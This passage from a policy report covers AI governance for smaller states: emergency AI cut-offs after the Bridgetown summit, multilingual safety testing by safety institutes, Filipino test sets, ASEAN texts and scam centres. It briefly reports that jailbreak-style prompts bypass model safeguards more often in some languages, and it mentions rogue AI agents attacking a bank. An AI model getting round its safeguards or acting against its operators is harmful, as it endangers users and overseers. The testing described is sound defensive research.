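| Its own use of a model | The ministry that bought it | Probably, through the contract |
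| All use of a model in Barbados | The developer, local internet companies and firms whose products contain the model | In part, through national law |
| An agent attacking Barbados from abroad | The developer, or the authorities where it is based | Probably not |

The first is close to what Mottley described as a condition of sale. A ministry can write it into a tender by requiring the right to leave at once without a penalty, take its data and get written confirmation that the service has stopped. A developer would lose little by agreeing, and Barbados has a choice of suppliers, so the ministry could go to a rival if one refused. But a ministry that uses AI to run a hospital's appointments needs another way to run them before it can safely turn the system off, and that costs money however good the contract is.

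Cutting off the whole country is harder, although blocking Barbados would be technically simple because developers already decide country by country where to offer their services. Users could get around the block by disguising their location, and many would reach the model through another company's software without knowing it. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A developer might also worry about setting a precedent, because a government could declare an emergency before an election and block a service that criticises it. The contract or law would need to define an emergency, set a time limit and let a court review the decision.

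A national cut-off might be useless to the hacked bank. If the attacker were in another country, blocking the model for Barbadians would leave the agent running. Only the developer, the operator or a government with authority over them could stop it. Nation News' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that American lawmakers were already trying in July to give the US government the power to order companies to turn off dangerous AI tools quickly. In this case, Barbados would need an emergency contact at the company and a promise that the company would act on a warning from Barbados, perhaps with help from the American government.

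#### Bargaining together

A group of countries would have a better chance than Barbados alone. Macron came closest to suggesting how when he argued in his video message that market access should depend on accepting the principles of France's Paris Call. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by then. Companies that signed had already promised to have ways of shutting down their systems, so Mottley's demand is more about who may order a shutdown than whether a switch should exist.

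If large markets required developers to obey an emergency order from a buyer country, developers would have to build the system and write the contract terms anyway, and extending both to Barbados would cost them little. A smaller state's best strategy may therefore be to get its wording into rules that large markets are already writing. The risk is that France or the European Union would keep the right to give the order for itself, leaving smaller states with a safer product but without that right.

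Smaller states could also negotiate as a region, with one tender and one set of terms. This would work best for services that governments buy themselves. The states would have to be willing to go without the model if the developer refused, and some might prefer a generous offer of their own. El Salvador, for example, accepted a free AI tutor for each public-school student, and a government that pays nothing has less to withhold. Still, companies want these markets. Smith told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. A company that wants to expand there has some reason to accept a cut-off, particularly if its competitors already have.

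### The Call to Action and the money

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks there.

They proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly set up the pools. Sharing makes sense because a small country might not fully use its own data centre, and the chips are expensive and soon become outdated. The members of a pool would still have to agree on where the chips go, who pays for electricity and repairs, and whose law protects the data.

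Such a pool of basic computing power would help with some safety work, such as running an open-weight model and testing its answers in local languages. Closed frontier models run on their developers' computers, so researchers could not run them on the pool and would need the developers' permission to examine them in depth. The pool would also be far too small to build a frontier model.

Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At the closing press conference he attributed the idea to the General Assembly. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-checking page, rated this "not supported" because Guterres had proposed the fund to the Assembly himself. His proposal still needs the support of governments, which a proposal from the Assembly would already have had.

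The UN had expected pledges as well as calls to action, but Xinhua's accounts and The Brussels Times report no sums, donors or delivery dates from the summit. The investment in capacity, the GPU pools and the fund are therefore best treated as appeals until someone finances them. The Finnish transport ministry's summary of the summit was similarly general. Its main message, according to Telecompaper, was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly.

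### The gap in incident response

To show why countries need this support, Gill cited the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, saying that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. He was talking about countries' ability to prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, so these teams probably help organisations contain cyberattacks and recover from them.

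The gap is huge, but the World Bank classed 87 economies as high-income in February 2026 and only 25 as low-income. Gill's figures come to nearly six teams per high-income economy and about one for every four low-income economies. The high-income average suggests that the total includes teams at companies, banks or universities as well as national ones. Preparedness may also vary among high-income countries, and Barbados, which is one of them, may have far fewer than six teams.

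The comparison also leaves out the 104 middle-income economies, which include the Philippines and most other developing countries. A team trained to deal with hacked computers may not know what to do about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in a local language. Such a team would help in Mottley's example, though, because a bank under attack by an AI agent would first need people who can disconnect its systems and restore its accounts. A government can train and pay these people without waiting for a developer to accept its conditions.

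## Testing AI systems in local languages and settings

Most safety tests of AI models are in English, although people use the models in many other languages. A ministry in Manila therefore cannot assume that a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English will also refuse them in Tagalog. Language is the easiest part of local relevance to measure, because testers can give a model the same request in two languages and compare the answers. Mottley's demand that Barbados should test AI on its own terms can be met only if someone runs such tests.

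### How testers build a safety evaluation

The fullest public example is a test in ten languages that members of the international network of AI safety institutes carried out in early 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe three main steps:

1. **Prompts:** The testers took 699 English prompts from three existing sets. Some ask for something harmful, and others are innocent questions that look similar. The institutes then translated them into nine languages.
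2. **Expected behaviour:** The testers defined an acceptable answer for each of five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. On privacy, for example, an acceptable answer does not help or encourage anyone to reveal private information.
3. **Grading:** An AI model, known as a judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not. People at the institutes marked the answers too, and their verdict counted if the two disagreed.

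The main result is the acceptability rate, the share of answers that pass. The testers also calculated how often the judge and the human graders disagreed, because an unreliable judge would make that rate meaningless.

Grading is difficult. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what such a test requires and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge passed the answer because it was factual and contained a warning. The human grader failed it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

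### What goes wrong in translation

At the New Delhi summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, the words for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally mean "thrown away water", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A chatbot that translates the phrase word for word could miss an emergency. A test translated from English might also miss the problem, because the translator could easily choose a formal medical term that few patients use.

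A translator can also change a prompt's meaning. In the ten-language test, one English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a harmless-sounding word that means "copy", and the model responded differently. The comparison therefore partly measured the translator's word choice, not just the model's safeguards.

Even well-translated tests can have problems, because laws differ between countries. Canada's institute ran its tests in Cantonese and graded the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was about breaking copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model would have done nothing wrong there by helping with the request.

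Medical tests of AI have a similar weakness. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Kenyan team criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for Western clinical assumptions and for neglecting tropical diseases. Even a perfect translation into Kiswahili would not fix these problems. Some harms may not show up in a model's answers. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub, which builds language tools, warned in New Delhi that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. Every answer such a tool gives could be harmless, so testers would have to study how families use it.

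Native speakers who write their own prompts can avoid many of these mistakes. Vij and colleagues also concluded that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each language and culture. But writing or adapting prompts locally takes longer and makes results from different countries harder to compare.

### How much less safe models are in other languages

In November 2026, the UN scientific panel published a brief on building AI capacity. The UN Innovation Network's summary of it, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. Models' safeguards are also easier to bypass in some low-resource languages. The panel points to evaluation sets developed with native speakers as a way for countries to check models themselves.

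For the ten-language test, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. One model, which Vij and colleagues do not identify, gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

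That gap is smaller than the general warnings might suggest, but some results were much worse than the averages. When prompts tried to make the models ignore their safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean are spoken in rich countries and have plenty of digital text, so the problem is not confined to low-resource languages. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

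The average difference between the two models was about as large as the gap between English and the weaker languages, and on some subjects in Kiswahili the models were up to 31 percentage points apart. A government that cannot make any model safer could therefore still protect people by comparing several models in its own language before buying one.

Kenya's institute found other weaknesses in the Kiswahili answers. The models sometimes replied in English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In some cases they refused a request but still gave part of what the user had asked for. Korean graders found 98 attacks that succeeded only in Korean and 29 that succeeded only in English. The Cantonese tests found no noticeable difference between Cantonese and English in how often answers were unacceptable.

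These results are mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced both models. The testers also used only one run per language and few graders. In the Japanese part, the graders could see which model had written an answer and the judge's assessment of it, which may have influenced them. Vij and colleagues say their main aim was to develop a common method, and the exercise is better evidence about how to test than about how safe today's models are.

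#### Whether AI judges can replace people

Automatic grading would make testing much cheaper, but the joint tests give little reason to rely on it alone. In the ten-language test, the AI judge's grades differed from human grades on more than 5% of answers in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The grades most often differed when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often passed these answers because of the warning.

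A later joint test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated English material into eight languages, had native speakers check it, and used two AI judges instead of one. Adan and colleagues report that the judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

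Kiswahili had not been among the six problem languages in the earlier test. A country therefore can't assume that a judge that worked well in one test will do so in the next, even in the same language. It needs people to check a sample each time.

#### Languages that are hard to test at all

Some languages have too little digital text for this kind of testing. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a joint article by Korea's AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), argues that most low-resource languages still cannot be systematically tested for safety. A model must first recognise the script and understand the language. Testers can then examine whether it follows instructions, reasons about context and recognises uncertainty, and only after that whether its safeguards work fully.

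This order helps prevent misleading results. A model that barely understands a language may give few harmful answers because it cannot understand the harmful questions. A new version that understands them may be more dangerous as well as more useful, so it should be tested even if the old version did well.

Song and colleagues also write that using AI in such languages can cost up to five times as much as in English, partly because models process unfamiliar grammar and alphabets less efficiently. Their paper presents an argument and a plan of work. It reports no test results and does not show how they arrived at the figure. If the figure is roughly right, the countries with the least money for testing also pay the most for each answer.

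The shortage of digital tools is an even more basic problem. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues estimate that mainstream devices and software do not properly support more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. Some of these languages lack a keyboard or a font. Pava and colleagues distinguish poor tool support from being low-resource, or having little text. Mongolian has a fair amount of text but incomplete tools, whereas Welsh has relatively little text but good tools, thanks to government support. The Welsh example suggests that government funding can do a lot for a small language.

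### Test sets for Filipino

Researchers have worked with native speakers on at least two test sets for Filipino, the national language of the Philippines, called KALAHI and Batayan. Jann Railey Montalan and colleagues published KALAHI in 2024. It contains 150 handwritten prompts about Filipino culture and values, and measures whether a model responds as an average Filipino would. The best model at the time got 46% of the questions right, compared with 89% for native speakers. This result doesn't show how well the models Filipinos use at the end of 2026 would perform.

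Batayan, from 2025, focuses more on language than culture. Its eight tasks test how well models understand, reason about and write Filipino, including Taglish, the mix of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos use every day. Native speakers adapted and checked the material to remove the stiff phrasing that translation often produces.

Neither set is mainly a safety test. A model could do well on both and still help a criminal, and a better grasp of Filipino manners might make its scam messages more convincing. But the two sets show that native speakers can produce careful tests of Filipino, and a safety set could use the same approach. It might include fake job offers abroad, voice fraud and sexual blackmail, written in both Taglish and formal Filipino. Its developers would need to define acceptable answers for each subject, because KALAHI's comparison with an average Filipino does not provide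 them. They would also have to repeat much of the work for Cebuano and the country's other languages.

### The network of institutes and Kenya's place in it

The institutes behind the joint tests dropped "safety" from their network's name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. The UK government said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. According to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), the members met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference.

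Adan and colleagues examined every member's role in the network's three published joint tests. Kenya, the network's only developing country, increased its contribution over time.

| Joint test | Subject | Languages | Kenya's recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on three benchmarks | 14 in the multilingual part | None |
| February 2025 | Safeguards on five subjects, and cybersecurity | 10 | Grading and analysis in Kiswahili |
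| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | 9 | Ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translation, grading and analysis |

By the third test, Kenya was adding risks from its own region to the test. Apart from the leaders, only the Kenyan and French institutes contributed new tasks. But the reports do not record Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and provided the grading guides. Adan and colleagues describe a "control gap" in which Kenya supplied content while others decided how to score it and had the means to repeat the test.

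Canada, a rich country, also translated, graded and analysed without any record of running a model, which weakens the idea that poverty explains this division of work. Adan and colleagues accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise. A small institute could sensibly spend its time on Kiswahili, which the other members cannot test well, and let Singapore operate the software.

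Kenya also depends less on Singapore than its role suggests, at least for the ten-language test. Singapore's testing software is open source, the prompts are public and both models were open-weight. Kenya could repeat that test without asking anyone, if it had the computing power. On the public record, its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no dedicated computing power. Adan and colleagues want each participant in future joint tests to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part, including its scoring. This would require little from the leading institutes beyond some coordination, and it would give Kenya experience it could use outside the network.

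### A network for countries without institutes

Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab thinks many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent research and civil society groups could do some of the institutes' work instead, because they see how people use AI in clinics, schools and government offices. Aneja launched a network for this purpose at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. It appeared in the event's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but the speakers called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

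Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. They announced five projects for the first year:

- tests for AI in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
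- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

The project on government purchasing may matter most to smaller states. A ministry has little power over how a company trains its models, but it can refuse to buy one that fails a test in the local language. If ministries did this, the network's tests would affect a company's income as well as its reputation.

The network cannot replace a public institute, because its members have no legal power to demand access to a model and governments do not have to act on their findings. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the launch "timely but also late". Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried about the number of AI safety networks starting at the same time, including in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. ASEAN has since added its own. For the Philippines, joining several networks would be useful only if they share test sets,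 since the same few specialists would probably have to attend all the meetings.

### What a country without an institute can test

A university team in the Philippines could repeat the ten-language test for Tagalog, a job closer in scale to a student research project than to the work of a national laboratory. The team would have to translate 699 prompts and, if it tested two models, grade about 1,400 answers. At three minutes per answer, grading would take one person about 70 hours, and having a second person grade every answer would double that. Translation could take longer. Canada's institute found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin instead and needed a great deal of correction.

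Several African teams have done research on language AI with modest resources. Adan and colleagues describe a South African group that collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested how well models recognised the feelings in them. The group had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on powerful graphics processors to study speech recognition. A safety test in one language would need much the same mix of local speakers, engineers and rented computers, although neither team was testing safeguards.

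Hardware is often not the main obstacle. In one study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis, using a single ordinary graphics card. Adan and colleagues attribute the reliance on Spain to a shortage of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the African sites. A government that buys chips before it pays a team to use them may therefore not be addressing the main obstacle first.

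Teams that do need more computing power may be able to get outside funding. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) reports that Britain is investing in a computing cluster for public institutions at the University of Cape Town. The UN panel also notes that countries can rent computing power. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel considers data the part of AI capacity with the highest reuse value, although it currently attracts the least investment. For example, a team can test each new model with the same Tagalog prompts, but it should keep some of them private in case developers train their models on the published ones.

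#### Access to the models

A team's access to a model limits what it can learn more than its budget does. An outside team normally sees only the answers of a closed model, unlike those of an open-weight one, where it can also inspect the model itself. Answers are enough to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Cebuano, but usually not why it does so or whether rarer failures remain.

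Many African teams use free credits from AI companies to pay for access. Adan and colleagues found that these credits run out at the end of a project or after a fixed amount, and that no programme renews them automatically. The companies do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. A team that depends on credits has some reason to avoid embarrassing the provider, even if nobody asks it to. Researchers who probe a model's weaknesses also risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

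None of the African projects had documented access to a closed model before its release. They could warn the public about a problem only after the company had decided to launch the model. The Norwegian and Finnish call for testing before release would help if governments acted on it, though a country without its own testers would then need an evaluator elsewhere to include its languages.

A country without an AI safety institute is unlikely to have the specialists, secure facilities and early access needed to test for the most severe dangers, such as whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It has to rely on British or American results for those. It can add the tests that British and American testers are least likely to run, such as whether the model's safeguards hold when the user writes in Tagalog.

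### Whether a common method is enough

A good compromise between international alignment and local relevance seems to be for institutes to agree on how to run a test and for each country to write its own prompts. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) similarly proposes identifying a global baseline of tools for checking AI systems, then working out where countries need to adapt them or develop new ones.

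This works well for procedures that make sense in any language, such as running each test several times, hiding the model's name from graders and checking AI judges against human graders.

The compromise works less well for comparing countries. If Filipinos and Kenyans write their own prompts, a score of 80% in Tagalog and 85% in Kiswahili may only mean that the Filipino prompts were harder. Translated prompts make the scores easier to compare but may miss the fraud and medical language that people meet in daily life. A sensible test would separately score a shared set of prompts that each country adapts carefully and a local set that it writes from scratch. Testers could then use the shared set to check whether a model is weaker in Tagalog than in English, and the local set to check whether it is safe enough for a Philippine bank.

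The hardest disagreement is over what counts as harm. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but the leading institutes' framework determined how to score them. Adan and colleagues argue that countries need a say in these decisions too, and they are right that local prompts alone do not provide it. But under full local control, a government could classify criticism of itself as harmful and then fail any model that helps people write it. Some international alignment on categories of harm would help protect that country's citizens by making such censorship harder to pass off as safety.

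Testing does not by itself oblige a developer to fix the problems it finds. Amir Banifatemi, the head of responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, complained at the launch of the Global South network that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A smaller state can create a penalty for the systems it buys by paying only if they pass tests in its own languages. For a free chatbot that millions already use, it would need a law or help from a country or bloc with a larger market.

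## ASEAN's common approach and the Philippine chairmanship of 2026

ASEAN, whose 11 members have about 700 million people, is the nearest bloc through which the Philippines could put pressure on AI companies. A regional approach is a possible middle way between global rules, over which smaller states have little influence, and national rules, which apply only within one country. Phar and Li (2026) argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that an American-Chinese hotline would help the two powers manage crises but would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier technology. So far, however, ASEAN has mostly given advice.

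### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's members decide by consultation and consensus, so any of them can block a text. Laos has the same formal power in ASEAN as Indonesia, and more than the Philippines has on the panel of the International AI Safety Report. But a common text can go no further than the most reluctant member will accept. ASEAN also has no regulator that can fine a company, and its members promise not to interfere in each other's affairs. Each government decides whether to turn a regional AI guide into law.

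ASEAN's chair changes every year and sets the priorities, much as each host of the AI summits brings a new theme. But ASEAN also has a permanent secretariat and standing committees that continue the work when the chair changes. These bodies include a working group on AI led by Singapore, according to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025).

ASEAN's members disagree about the great powers, as Indonesia's participation in the Shanghai organisation and the Philippines' in Pax Silica show. ASEAN responds by working with all sides. In his *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* in Shanghai in July 2026, its secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, praised China's leadership and proposed closer coordination "on standards, capacity-building, and cross-border data and safety norms" (Kao, 2026). Four months later, ASEAN's leaders discussed AI standards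 with Australia and online fraud with the United States.

### The guides and the safety network

ASEAN has three main texts on AI, all voluntary, and a binding agreement on digital trade that also mentions AI.

| Text | Date | Legal force | What it means for a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Voluntary | Encourage companies to follow common principles |
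| Expanded guide on generative AI | January 2025 | Voluntary | Extend those policies to systems such as chatbots and image generators |
| Declaration on an AI safety network | October 2025 | Voluntary | Share knowledge and help coordinate research |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed November 2026 | Binding once in force | Cooperate on AI, alongside commitments on digital trade |

The 2024 guide is mainly for companies that develop or use AI commercially. It has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and Kao calls it a "baseline standard" for the region. A Philippine bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could consult it when deciding which refusals an employee should review, but the guide is not legally binding.

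The guide closely follows a framework that Singapore had already written for its own companies, so although it comes from Southeast Asia, it suits some members better than others. A ministry in Laos has far fewer specialists than one in Singapore and may find Singapore's methods almost as hard to apply as Britain's. Members also look outside the region when they write national rules. The Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* describes AI governance in the region as a task of translating European, American and Chinese models into local institutions.

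ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI within a year. The new version, which again draws on a Singaporean framework, lists deepfakes, impersonation and fraud among the risks. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025), the secretary-general said that digital ministers had approved both this guide and a roadmap for responsible AI in January 2025, but Chua and colleagues describe the roadmap as released in March and not yet endorsed.

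The safety network is ASEAN's closest equivalent so far to the institutes that test frontier models. The declaration ASEAN (2025) adopted in Kuala Lumpur creates a forum for cooperation. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. Civil society groups, universities and companies may take part. The leaders left ministers to settle the network's structure and funding, with Malaysia in charge of the next steps.

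Progress has been slow. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that the digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026 and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. In July, nine months after the leaders' declaration, Kao said the network was still to be formally established "within this year".

### The study of 11 countries

Chua and colleagues cover the ten countries then in ASEAN, plus Timor-Leste, which joined in October 2025. Their study is a joint project of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024. AI Safety Asia held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025 with more than 30 people from government, business, universities and civil society.

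The study has four main findings. All the governments consider AI important, though for somewhat different reasons. They prefer to learn from other countries' experience before regulating, and they try to balance safety with business. The region's diversity gives it a wide range of ideas but makes cooperation harder. Many of the countries also have poor data, weak cybersecurity and too few specialists.

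Southeast Asian countries differ widely in how prepared they are. Singapore published its first national AI strategy in 2019, and Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam had one by the end of 2022. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no finished strategy when the study came out. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research institute, considered the Philippines' national AI governance less comprehensive than its neighbours', even though the country was among the first in the region to publish a strategy.

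Chua and colleagues make ten recommendations. They want ASEAN to harmonise its members' approaches without requiring identical rules. For example, Singapore and Laos could define a serious AI incident in the same way even if only Singapore required companies to report one. They also want the region to cooperate on research, training and catastrophic risks, and to deal pragmatically with the great powers. National governments, they argue, should carry out existing policies better, collect more data, address frontier risks and simplify their institutions.

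These recommendations rely heavily on the views of invited experts. People who accept an invitation from an AI safety organisation probably worry more about AI safety than the average official does, which may help explain the attention to catastrophic risk. The published list of 36 contributors includes the panellists. Eleven contributors worked for AI Safety Asia or Brookings, some in communications or design. Only one, Elmer Peramo of the Department of Science and Technology, worked for a Philippine institution, and none worked for an institution in Myanmar.

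A roundtable is a good way to learn what officials find difficult, but it cannot show how often AI harms people in Cambodia or how many Vietnamese companies test their systems. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their country profiles summarise the main points of the discussions rather than cover every policy. The study also predates the safety network and the Philippine chairmanship.

### What the Philippines wanted and what ASEAN adopted

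The Philippines originally had a much bigger plan for its year as chair. In January 2024, Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the House of Representatives, said at Davos that in 2026 the country would present ASEAN with a legal framework for AI based on Philippine draft legislation (Reuters, *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says*, 2024).

By December 2025 the plan looked doubtful. RSIS pointed out that ASEAN can take years to finish a binding agreement and that other members had more credibility on AI rules. It thought frameworks for sectors such as health care and finance would suit the Philippines better. Bernama's *Philippines To Promote Ethical AI Use As 2026 ASEAN Chair* (2025) quotes a foreign ministry official on using AI safely, ethically and sustainably, aims that every member could accept.

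The Philippines then concentrated on helping small businesses use AI. In the chair's statement that ASEAN (2026) adopted in Cebu in May, leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for a hub offering small firms AI tools, training, advice and shared computing power. They also looked forward to a declaration on AI and small firms, due in November. The subject was popular because these firms make up about 95% of businesses in the region. The chair's priorities and the economic part of the statement present AI mainly as a tool for business, health care and research.

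The leaders also welcomed ASEAN's first shared high-performance computing facility. It has a capacity of 4.2 petaflops and is open to all members. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, reaches about 1 petaflop in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, and less than a tenth of that in the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulations. The facility is therefore equivalent to between four and about 60 of these chips, depending on which type of arithmetic ASEAN used to measure its capacity. Like the chip pools proposed in Bridgetown, it could help with local testing but not with training a frontier model.

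Romualdez's legal framework does not seem to have reached the leaders. The binding text of the November summit was the digital economy agreement. Ministers signed it on 14 November, and it should take effect in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had said in October that the agreement would guide the region on AI, as CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026) reports. It may do so on data flows and online safety, which it also covers. On AI, the leaders described it as a basis for cooperation, which places few specific obligations on members.

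Marcos called the chairmanship a success and cited more than 100 outcomes (Sarabia, 2026, *Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes*). The total includes outcomes on trade and security, and it is weak evidence of how much effect any of the outcomes will have.

#### Appeals and offers from outside

On 16 November, a week before the Bridgetown summit, Guterres urged ASEAN's leaders to develop AI responsibly and close the digital divide. He also wanted developing countries to have more say in setting rules and building institutions (Silvestre, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*, 2026). His emphasis on access fitted the Philippine programme well. The next day, India made a narrower promise to work with ASEAN on using AI responsibly in disaster management, including early warnings (IANS, *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*,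 2026). This could be valuable to the Philippines, where typhoons hit every year.

Australia's offer came closest to addressing frontier safety. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a digital cooperation package to reduce barriers to digital trade, train workers and develop AI safety standards. AAP's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) notes that he gave little detail on how Australia would fund or carry out the package.

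Albanese called the standards "world-leading", but his government does not plan to introduce them to parliament until early 2027. They would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development. If they become law, developers will have to prepare for evaluations to sell in Australia, and ASEAN could ask for the results at little extra cost. It would also have to ask for tests in its members' languages. Some members may be wary of the offer, because Australia had just signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains.

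### Scam centres

Scam centres are compounds or offices from which criminal groups defraud people online. They are a major problem in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and have also operated in the Philippines. The workers who carry out the fraud are often victims too. *Southeast Asian leaders, with US and Chinese counterparts, will renew alarm* (Gomez, 2026) describes how recruiters lure workers into the centres, where their captors threaten and even torture those who try to escape or refuse orders. The fraud has cost people in Asia, the United States and elsewhere billions of dollars.

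Scams are a central harm in Southeast Asia but get little attention in most texts on frontier AI, including those from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. The 2026 safety report covers them but lacks good data.

This is partly because a scam does not need a frontier model. A criminal can use an open-weight model to write friendly messages in good English or Japanese, and another program to create a fake face or voice. Most of the messages would pass a safety test, because asking a stranger how their day was is not dangerous in itself. The harm comes from thousands of such conversations and from the confinement of the people conducting them, and a threshold for dangerous capabilities would detect neither.

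Governments can intervene at several stages, but AI developers are directly involved in only one of them.

| Stage | Who can intervene | ASEAN's main response |
|---|---|---|
| A false job offer attracts a worker | Labour ministries and job platforms | Recruitment declaration (2026), voluntary |
| The group confines the worker | Police and border officials | Convention against trafficking, binding |
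| The worker defrauds strangers online | Telecoms companies, social media and AI developers | Guides on scams and generative AI, voluntary |
| Suspects flee abroad | Prosecutors and courts | Extradition treaty (2025), binding once in force |

ASEAN has therefore accepted binding rules on parts of the problem, but not on AI. In May, the leaders were still waiting for members to ratify the extradition treaty. They also wanted members to apply the principle of not punishing trafficked people for crimes others forced them to commit. This principle matters to investigators as well as victims, because a worker who expects to go to prison for fraud has little reason to report the centre.

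#### The recruitment declaration

On 15 November ASEAN adopted a Philippine-led declaration on fair recruitment, as reported in *ASEAN adopts Phl-led declaration to protect migrant workers* (Angeles, 2026). According to *ASEAN moves to crack down on migrant worker abuse* (Galaura, 2026), members committed to banning excessive recruitment fees, preventing discrimination and regulating recruitment agencies more strictly. Silvestre reports that the declaration also covers digital platforms, where false job offers lure people into trafficking and scam centres.

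The declaration tackles the first stage in the table. Lower fees would help because a worker who has borrowed money to get a job abroad is easier to trap. Stricter rules for agencies will help less if the recruiter is an anonymous account on a messaging app, so much depends on whether governments can get platforms to remove these job offers quickly. The declaration does little for people who lose their savings to a scam, except by making it harder for the centres to find staff. If criminals replace those staff with AI agents, trafficking could fall while fraud increases.

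Villanueva (2026), in *600,000 OFWs to benefit from ASEAN migrant worker declaration*, reports that about 600,000 Filipinos working in Southeast Asia stand to benefit. This is the number of people the declaration could cover, not a forecast of how many it will protect. The Philippines' long experience of sending workers abroad may have made it more persuasive on recruitment than on AI law.

Other agreements dealt with the fraud itself. At a summit with the United States on 17 November, leaders adopted ten principles for cooperation between governments and companies against online scams, which Marcos called a major outcome (Nuval, 2026, *Adoption of anti-scam principles key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*). Australia agreed to regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, scam centres and trafficking. According to a draft statement quoted by Gomez, the leaders of a wider group including the United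 States and China planned to express "grave concern" about scams and to share information on threats. The United States and China agree on little about AI governance, but citizens of both countries lose money to the scam centres.

### Soft law or binding rules

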